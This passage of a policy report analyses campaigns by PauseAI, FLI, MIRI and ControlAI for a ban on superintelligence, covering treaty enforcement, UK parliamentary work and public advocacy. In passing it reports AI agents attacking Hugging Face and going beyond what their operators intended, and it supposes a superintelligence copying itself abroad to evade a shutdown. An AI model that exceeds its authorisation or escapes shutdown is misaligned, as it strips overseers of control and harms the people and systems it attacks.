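He also pointed out that AI is a much bigger business than those that treaties have restricted before. The market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth around $10 billion when countries agreed to phase them out. Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion at the time of his talk. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is the size of a market and the other is a company's stock-market value, but AI companies have far more money to resist a treaty than CFC makers had.

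### What the other three propose

#### PauseAI

PauseAI's agency would resemble the IAEA. PauseAI suggests that governments catch forbidden training runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, following financial transactions, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting data centers, AI developers and chip factories. MIRI proposes mostly the same methods. But PauseAI doesn't explain who would choose the inspectors, how they would get into a military site or what would happen to a country that refused them entry. It refers readers to *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 paper on tracking chips that PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, co-wrote.

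In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes explain that PauseAI sees its job as building public support and deliberately leaves most policy drafting to organizations such as ControlAI and MIRI. They describe the eventual goal as a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it.

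PauseAI disagrees with MIRI about vetoes. Its 2025 proposal calls for a new way of making treaties that no single country can block, because ordinary negotiations are slow and earlier AI summits had produced nothing legally binding. PauseAI also wants every country to join and considers American and Chinese participation crucial. These aims conflict, because a treaty generally binds only the countries that join it. The US or China could stay out, and the treaty would fail if either did. MIRI would give each of them a veto, which is less democratic but gives both governments a reason to sign.

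#### FLI

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence doesn't mention enforcement. FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, discussed it on 28 September 2026, when he responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, Brakel (2026) asked countries to invest more in technology that can verify how people use AI hardware. He said this could make possible a future international deal that includes both China and the United States.

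This is a sensible priority because secure chips are one of the main things MIRI's agreement lacks. If they took five years to develop and governments wanted a deal in two, inspectors would have to check existing chips in person, or those chips would have to stay off. Brakel didn't say how much countries should spend or which technology they should fund. He also demanded independent, binding oversight of AI companies, and said governments must not protect them from liability in return for their cooperation.

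#### ControlAI

ControlAI's UK bill would leave enforcement to the Home Secretary. The bill would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, but it would not give foreign inspectors access to British data centers. China would therefore have to trust the Home Office or rely on its own intelligence services to find out whether a British laboratory was breaking the law.

This is normal for a national law, and a later treaty could add international inspections. The bill requires customer records from suppliers of computing. Those records would help with inspections, because a government that already knew who was renting large amounts of computing could quickly fill in much of MIRI's chip register. But if the government was keeping the records, they would not reveal a secret government project to other countries.

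### Which country should go first

PauseAI thinks individual countries should pause now, and names the United States in particular, or even California alone, because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. But it says a lasting pause has to be global, because nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is more pessimistic and says the group doesn't expect any single country to pause. The two positions are compatible, since one is about what countries should do and the other is about what they probably will do. But they are awkward for PauseAI's volunteers, because an American who asks a senator for a national pause is asking for something the organization doesn't expect to happen and doesn't think would be enough.

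Da Rui and Fournes explain more convincingly how national action could lead to a treaty. They expect that as more countries adopt rules for AI, holding out will become harder for the others. A crisis could then make a binding agreement possible, if campaigners had already built public support and experts had a workable plan ready.

PauseAI has also proposed the chip industry as a quicker route to a pause. Nearly all the chips used for training depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so PauseAI argues that the whole AI industry would pause if any one of these companies did. *One year of PauseAI UK* likewise bases enforcement of a global pause on the concentrated supply chain. Under this approach, the Dutch government could do more than the governments of most larger countries by stopping ASML's exports.

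PauseAI overstates how quickly a supply-chain pause would work. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could continue making chips with the ones it has. If TSMC stopped too, companies could still train models on the millions of chips already in their data centers, which is why MIRI's agreement covers existing chips. A supply-chain pause would keep the industry from growing and slow it more each year as chips wore out, but it wouldn't stop the next training run.

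ControlAI wants one country to legislate and then build a coalition, and the British bill is its most advanced attempt. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027, which would give it a good opportunity to recruit other countries. Because Britain has fewer leading AI companies than the United States, it would give up less by going first, but its law would also stop less of the dangerous work.

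MIRI claims that superintelligence would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. Scher and colleagues begin with the US and China because these countries lead in AI and have the power to bring in the rest, while a coalition of willing but unimportant countries could not prevent the threat. They suggest that the US prepare before any deal by tracking chips, setting up a team to work on secure hardware and establishing AI hotlines with China. ControlAI and PauseAI, by contrast, want a country to restrict its own companies before it has a deal.

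FLI's Brakel called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, and to prepare "in parallel" for a deal that includes China and the United States. He didn't ask any particular country to go first. Pressure is also weaker than a legal ban, so on this question FLI is somewhere between ControlAI and MIRI. A cautious government could accept FLI's approach most easily, because it could start without promising to hold back its own companies even if other countries don't.

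### Would a national ban just move AI development abroad?

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser safety rules. Companies might move abroad to escape the ban, or stay and obey it while foreign rivals overtook them.

Moving abroad would be hard for the largest American companies. They would need to find huge amounts of electricity there and take their chips with them, which the government could block with export controls. British laboratories could leave much more easily, because their researchers can relocate and many of the laboratories already use data centers abroad. ControlAI's bill would probably no longer cover a London team once it had moved to California.

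Foreign rivals are the bigger problem for an American ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they might have a couple of years before another country caught up. If MIRI's six-month estimate is right, FLI's 2023 argument that other countries couldn't catch up during its pause would barely hold for six months and fail for anything longer.

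The estimate of six months may be too low, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to study. The US could also gain time by tightening its controls on chips, but it would eventually have to choose between resuming development and letting China take the lead.

PauseAI accepts much of the objection that a pause by one country would fail. It warns that an uncooperative country might then build the first AGI, and proposes a global treaty. MIRI also agrees that a lone pause would fail, so it would enforce its agreement everywhere. Requiring every country to take part is a good answer to the objection, but it makes success depend on a deal that neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to.

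The objection applies most strongly to ControlAI because it wants a country to act before others have promised anything. If other governments refused to follow, Britain would face the same danger from foreign superintelligence as before, but would have fewer researchers and companies through which to influence what happened. ControlAI could reply that banning a product nobody sells yet would do a country little harm. But the bill's rules on automated research and hacking skills could drive ordinary AI companies away.

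Brakel's statement doesn't address what would happen if only Western companies limited recursive self-improvement. Chinese companies might use it to catch up, possibly before the hardware for checking a deal was ready. FLI would therefore need either a quick agreement with China or limits loose enough for American companies to stay ahead.

How much this matters depends on what superintelligence would do for the country that built it. Scher calls building it self-destructive, because a system that nobody could control would kill its makers along with everyone else. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have their own reasons to stop, and an American pause wouldn't give them an advantage. If they thought their engineers could control it, they would probably keep going and might see the pause as an opportunity.

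An American pause could still be useful as an opening offer. The US could stop for a few months and promise to extend the pause only if China also stopped and let inspectors in. This would show Chinese leaders that the US took the danger seriously enough to give up part of its lead. If they refused, the US would have lost some of that lead, but it could resume development before a Chinese company overtook it.

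## ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI's plan for one country to legislate first has gone furthest in Britain. The group began contacting members of Parliament in December 2024, and by September 2026 it had more than 125 supporters in the UK's legislatures and a bill in the House of Commons. The government rejected the bill, but in November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, which was part of what ControlAI had asked for.

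### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff wrote to MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords), offered each a private briefing on the risk of extinction, and then asked them to sign a short statement. Those who signed could go on to speak publicly, take part in debates or propose changes to the law. ControlAI calls its wider strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Under this plan, it writes specific policies, explains the danger to everyone involved in making or shaping laws, and asks each of them to take a public position.

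The fullest account of the campaign is a 2026 evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited resources. Its two authors, one of whom posts as lgonza, belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded. They count 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so they could not vote on a bill at Westminster.

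By then ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if every meeting had been with a different politician who hadn't yet signed, that rate would give only about 78 signatures, so dozens of supporters probably signed by email or before their meeting. Persuading nearly half is impressive for such an unusual subject, but politicians who agree to discuss human extinction are likely to be more open to persuasion than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI shouldn't expect to persuade half of the remaining MPs.

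Members of the public play a smaller part. ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support it partly because they have received thousands of messages from ordinary people. UK subscribers to its mailing list have sent more than 10,000 emails, but the evaluators estimate that these directly produced only five to ten of the 125 signatures. Most of the emails came after mid-2025, when the briefings were already working. ControlAI has since set up local groups called Citizens Chapters, which may make constituents more important.

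The list of supporters grew quickly at first. It passed 100 in December 2025, a year after the campaign began, and gained about 25 more names in the next five months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July, and Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the bill, was still using that figure when he argued for the bill in PoliticsHome. Recruitment seems to have slowed considerably after the spring, although ControlAI may have shifted its focus to the bill or stopped updating the total.

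### What the supporters have agreed to

The statement asks for much less than the bill. It cites warnings about extinction by scientists and AI company chiefs, praises specialized AI for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, so Labour MPs can sign it without asking their own party's government for anything new.

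The campaign's supporters want different things. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP and one of its most prominent supporters, told Ahmed that success for her would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. She did not mention a prohibition. Lord Browne (2026), a former defense secretary who also signed, argues in a piece for the defense think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on prohibiting superintelligence.

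Starting with the mild wording is sensible, since a politician who has signed once is easier to approach for something bigger. But it also makes the total easy to misread. On the page about its UK work, ControlAI invites the public to ask their MPs for a law prohibiting superintelligence and displays the lawmakers who support its campaign, so a reader could easily conclude that all of them want a ban.

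### Debates and questions

PauseAI contributed more than ControlAI to the first parliamentary debate on AI safety in this period. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened the debate on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). PauseAI helped him prepare.

ControlAI's supporters were more active in the House of Lords, where Lord Fairfax led a debate on 8 January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These demands are close to ControlAI's full program.

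Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked ministers what plans they had for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its help, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked ControlAI and saw the Lords' second debate on the matter within a month as a sign of growing concern. Fairfax, Hunt and Foster had all signed the campaign statement.

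Debates like these can't change the law, but a minister has to reply. Answering the peers whom ControlAI had helped, Baroness Lloyd began with AI's potential to transform science, public services and economic growth. According to Parallel Parliament, Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence might arrive, and Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He said the government was assessing the risks through its research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

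The government still had other priorities. When asked about AI legislation in the Lords on 16 July, a minister said the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The "kill switch" amendment

ControlAI first tried to change the law by amending a government bill. It helped write an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water. Sobel proposed the amendment on 18 March 2026, and eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it.

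The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency would require a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and presents this as potentially the first legal definition of the term.

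An off-switch for data centers would be most useful against AI systems well short of superintelligence, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Investigators could work out which computers those agents were running on. Shutting down British data centers wouldn't stop a system that had already copied itself to computers abroad, and a system clever enough to overpower the state might well do that before anyone declared an emergency.

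An amendment to a government bill usually has a better chance than a separate bill, because the government makes sure its own bills get enough debating time. But the government's majority can also vote the amendment down. By the autumn, the bill had moved to the House of Lords, and there is no sign that the Commons had accepted the shutdown power. 10 Downing Street did not mention such a power when it listed the bill's main measures at the start of December.

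Peers were still trying to add rules on AI. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to give AISI statutory powers and cited the Hugging Face attack. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government opposed. These proposals are less dramatic than a kill switch, but an AISI with legal powers could demand information from developers before an emergency began.

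### Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP who isn't a minister ten minutes to argue for a new law. One opponent may speak for the same length of time, and the Commons then decides whether to let the MP introduce the bill. The procedure is a good way to get attention for an idea, because the speech takes place in the main chamber at a busy time of day, but it doesn't guarantee the bill any time for debate afterward.

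Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham a letter asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through a "coalition of the willing". Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

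The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement, because the letter's signatories endorsed a particular bill. Several of them, including the Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Foster, had signed the statement first, so ControlAI's step-by-step approach had worked for them at least. But even if all the letter's signatories had been MPs, they would have made up little more than a tenth of the 650-member Commons.

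The government said that the bill was not the right approach. On the day Sobel introduced it, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Some of ControlAI's proposals might still be adopted, since its bill also treats superintelligence as a threat to national security and many of its rules on precursors could stand without the ban. For example, a government that opposed the ban could still require suppliers of computing to keep records of their customers.

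#### Why bills like this rarely become law

Private member's bills, which come from MPs who aren't ministers, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays in each session for them. MPs who won places in a ballot at the start of the session get the best slots, and bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind theirs.

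When debate ends on a Friday afternoon, a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs haven't reached. If even one MP shouts "Object", that bill can't go forward that day. Government whips, who organize their party's votes, routinely object to bills that ministers oppose. The sponsor can name another Friday, but an MP usually objects again, and the bill lapses when the session ends.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on Friday 13 November. The press appears not to have reported what happened to it that day. Most likely, MPs never reached it or someone objected. Newspapers would almost certainly have covered it if MPs had voted for the bill against the government's wishes.

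MLex notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, and Sobel seems to have had the same aim. He wrote in PoliticsHome that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". By that standard, the bill helped the campaign somewhat, because the government had to take a public position on a ban within days.

#### Ben Lake's Commons debate

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who signed the statement, led a debate on the risks of advanced AI on 19 November. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced it for the evening of 26 October, but it seems to have moved. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first debate on the subject in the main Commons chamber.

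Before the debate, Lake said he would ask the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence" and introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. In a Backbench Business debate like this one, a committee of MPs chooses the subject from other MPs' requests, so the government couldn't keep the debate off the agenda, as it can with a bill. However, the government didn't have to do what Lake asked.

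### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other parliamentary committees, and read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It told him that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

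Burnham wants the G20 to agree what he calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

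Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

ControlAI would get some of what it wants from this plan:

| ControlAI's aim | Burnham's position |
|---|---|
| Recognition of superintelligence as a threat to security and human survival | Partly met. He warned that people could lose control of AI, but 10 Downing Street's announcement mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction |
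| International talks led by Britain through the G20 | Met |
| Binding regulation of the most powerful systems | Not met. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing |
| A ban on automated AI research | Not met |
| A ban on superintelligence, in Britain and then worldwide | Not met |

The compact would be an agreement about how to develop advanced AI, whereas ControlAI wants an agreement not to develop superintelligence at all. The compact's first guardrail, a promise that people can always step in, could in principle lead to the same result. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as ControlAI believes, then nobody could build one and keep that promise. But a company that disagreed would claim that its system met the standard, so the compact would need someone with the authority to reject that claim.

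Enforcement would be a bigger problem. The G20 works by consensus and can't bind its members, so the compact would have no legal force unless countries also passed laws or signed a treaty. The United States may not agree even to a voluntary version. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. China's consent would matter just as much. Both countries are in the G20, so Burnham could try to persuade them there, but either could block the compact.

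Timing is another difference. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for governments to act immediately instead of waiting for another warning. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit in November 2027, but he did not announce a British law on frontier AI to cover the year before it.

Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Lake welcomed the plan and said there was "no time to lose". He asked for common standards and safeguards, so an agreement well short of a ban might satisfy him. Supporters like Lake could make it harder for ControlAI to hold out for a ban if the government offers them the binding regulation they requested in their statement.

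The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke more strongly than Burnham about the danger. On 2 December, when Times Radio asked him about the possibility of human extinction, he said, "I'm incredibly worried about it." But LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* also quotes him as arguing that Britain can reduce the risks in the long term only by building its own AI, shaped by British values. ControlAI has persuaded many people of the risk, and some of them, including Berger, want Britain to build more AI as well as regulate it.

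### How much of this did ControlAI cause?

#### The evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum

The evaluators compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which helped bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on EU membership. They looked at how many politicians each campaign recruited, how long this took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most efficient.

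ControlAI started with unusual disadvantages. When its campaign began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair and a sympathetic press, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

The comparison looks less favorable if it includes only MPs, who have the final say on almost all legislation. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while some of the other totals don't. Using the evaluators' own numbers, and taking half of the 93 Westminster supporters to be MPs, the rates are roughly these:

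| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour, which the evaluators consider its closest equivalent, though Zero Hour had fewer staff working on Parliament. Matching that rate is still a good result, because Zero Hour's cause was well known and ControlAI's was unfamiliar. ControlAI did better in the Lords, where it signed up about 2.9 peers a month compared with Zero Hour's 0.8, which helps explain why ControlAI's first debates took place there.

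The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as requiring a high level of commitment from politicians. This seems generous, since the statement is a call for the government to keep a promise and names no particular law. Zero Hour, which has the same rating, asked politicians to back a specific bill. A fairer comparison would probably use the letter to Burnham, which had more than 70 signatures from both Houses.

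The evaluators disclose that ControlAI supplied much of their data and commented on their draft. They recommend more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Their evidence can't support that claim, because they compare how quickly campaigns collected names but don't estimate how much a signature changes policy or how much a change in British policy would reduce the risk. They acknowledge that it is still largely unclear whether parliamentary support will lead to new laws.

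The evaluators also counted the meetings that ministers had about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 530, while ControlAI had about one. In the department then responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The comparison is uneven, as they admit, because ControlAI concentrated on MPs and peers who weren't ministers. But it shows a weakness in the strategy, since a government with a comfortable majority can ignore those MPs and peers.

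#### The incidents of summer 2026

The government may have changed its tone because AI itself became more alarming, rather than because of ControlAI's campaign. ControlAI had its 125 supporters by May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack can't have produced those signatures. It may have helped with the bill and the letter, which both came afterward.

Ministers' own explanations mostly concern events and technical evidence. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. These developments would have worried the government even without ControlAI.

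By November, Burnham had a more immediate reason to act. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline, and he told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so.

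ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office before Burnham took over in July, so his own advisers may not have heard its arguments. If those arguments had been the main influence on him, he would probably also have talked about superintelligence and extinction. Instead he talked about recursive self-improvement and cyberattacks, and relied on AISI's letter. The clearest overlap is the G20, since the September letter had asked him to use the presidency in much this way. But he was about to chair the group anyway, and it was an obvious place to raise the issue.

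The evidence is much stronger for what happened inside Parliament. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, helped write the shutdown amendment and published the letter, and peers thanked it for supporting their debate. Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably still have discussed the summer's incidents, but an MP probably wouldn't have had a detailed ban on superintelligence ready by September. This fits the view of da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI that a crisis can lead to an agreement if campaigners have prepared for it. So far, though, the government has responded to the crisis with a plan quite different from ControlAI's.

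### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI is using the same approach elsewhere with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The evaluators credit this work with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, and ControlAI has started a Canadian campaign that openly asks for a prohibition. If many lawmakers sign, that will be better evidence that politicians who accept the danger will also accept a ban.

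In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. Congress has 535 voting members, so ControlAI had reached perhaps a fifth of their offices, mostly through staff. It has also begun briefing lawmakers in Germany, where its work is at an earlier stage than in Britain.

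## Open letters, protests and a book: how FLI, PauseAI and MIRI campaign

FLI, PauseAI and MIRI campaign mainly in public, while ControlAI does most of its work in private briefings with lawmakers. FLI recruits famous people and buys advertising, PauseAI organizes volunteers, and MIRI has published a bestselling book. Each group can count things such as signatures or marchers, but it is much harder to tell whether any of them has changed what governments do.

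| | FLI | PauseAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main activities | Open letters, conferences, advertising, polls | Marches, local groups, emails to politicians | A book, policy papers, interviews |
| Main audience | Voters, and leaders of churches, unions and political movements | Passers-by, journalists, local politicians | General readers and national security officials |
| What people can count | Signatures, money spent, poll results | Marchers, chapters | Sales, reviews |
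| What remains unknown | Whether supporters of AI regulation also want a ban | Whether marches persuade anyone who wasn't already worried | Whether readers act on the book |

### FLI's coalition

#### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

People who agree on little else signed FLI's statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists these among others:

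- Eight Nobel laureates, and AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao
- Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known media figures on the American right
- Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces
- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland
- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson
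- The musicians Kate Bush and Grimes, and the actor Stephen Fry
- Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, and Bloomberg began its report with them instead of the scientists. Celebrities can get a technical subject into the news. But FLI's list mentions seven former members of Congress and no current ones. ControlAI recruits politicians who can still vote on a bill.

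Bannon's name may be the most useful politically. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* treats it as a possible sign of growing unease among right-wing populists, when people with Silicon Valley ties held influential jobs in the Trump administration.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that organized a 2023 statement on extinction risk, calls the signatories of FLI's letter the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who defended the letter by arguing that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details of a policy. MIRI published such details a month later in its draft treaty, although it had started the draft before FLI released the letter.

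#### How many people signed

More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, and almost 65,000 had signed by the time FLI sent out its next newsletter. Growth then nearly stopped, and in July 2026 FLI showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the online petition group Ekō.

The number has since almost doubled, reaching 134,015 on 23 October 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's page on AI. That is more than four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. FLI gained the extra 62,625 names in about three months. In that time, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Those events probably prompted many of the new signatures, though FLI may also have added names from another partner's petition.

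The number of signatures is a weak measure of public opinion. Anyone can sign in a few seconds, and in 2023 pranksters put false names, including Xi Jinping's, on FLI's earlier letter. Also, 134,000 people worldwide are far too few to worry most governments. The famous names are harder to fake and have probably done more for the campaign.

#### From a secret meeting to the Pro-Human Assembly

In January 2026, FLI brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott in New Orleans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump.

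FLI turned the discussions into the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it released in March. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the signatories. Ekō is now collecting signatures from the public for the declaration too and promises to deliver it to policymakers and company executives.

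FLI's next big event was the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026, which brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom. Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that they showed little sign of agreeing on what to do. Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers," wanted to cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and send all Chinese nationals home from American laboratories.

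This disagreement matters for FLI's demand because a worldwide ban needs China's cooperation. A treaty with inspectors would require the sort of technical exchange that Bannon wants to end. FLI can keep both men in the coalition as long as it only asks for human control of AI, but it could lose one of them if it negotiated the terms of a ban.

Members of Congress from both parties also spoke. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, rejected Trump's view that AI needs no safeguard beyond a strong president. But Roy also suspected that AI executives who call for a slowdown might want a monopoly. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought a bill she had introduced with a Republican for independent evaluators of frontier models. Her bill is a much smaller step than prohibiting superintelligence.

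The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The Assembly may have encouraged her, but so may the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had endorsed a slowdown that weekend. The Assembly cannot have led to Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which his office had already announced on 3 September.

#### "Protect What's Human"

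In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. FLI said it would spend up to $8 million on it, more than it spent on all its marketing and communications in 2025. The ads ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said it wanted to reach people who were already feeling AI's impact. All five states were also due to elect senators that November, which was probably another reason for choosing them.

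*Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes one of the ads, in which a narrator wonders whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with the slogan "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The ads don't ask for a ban on superintelligence. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and Character.ai after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign.

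About 30 million people live in the five states, so $8 million is roughly 27 cents per person. That buys much more exposure than the other campaigns can afford. PauseAI's entire spending from 2023 to mid-2026 would have covered less than a tenth of the $8 million. American tax law bars charities such as FLI from supporting or opposing candidates, so FLI could use the ads to ask viewers to support regulation but not to vote for anyone.

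#### The midterm elections

Two days after the November 2026 elections, FLI's head of US policy claimed the results as a victory in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). He wrote that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He criticized AI companies over companion chatbots for children, the replacement of workers and data centers in unwilling communities, but didn't mention superintelligence.

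He was right that candidates who wanted to regulate AI did well. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs such candidates, won all six races in which it spent money. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement. Democrats might well have won most of the same seats if AI hadn't been an issue.

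The clearest results concerned data centers. Voters in ten states decided local questions about them, and in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts they chose new restrictions or rejected new developments. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more cautious about these results. It points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to rules about zoning and approval.

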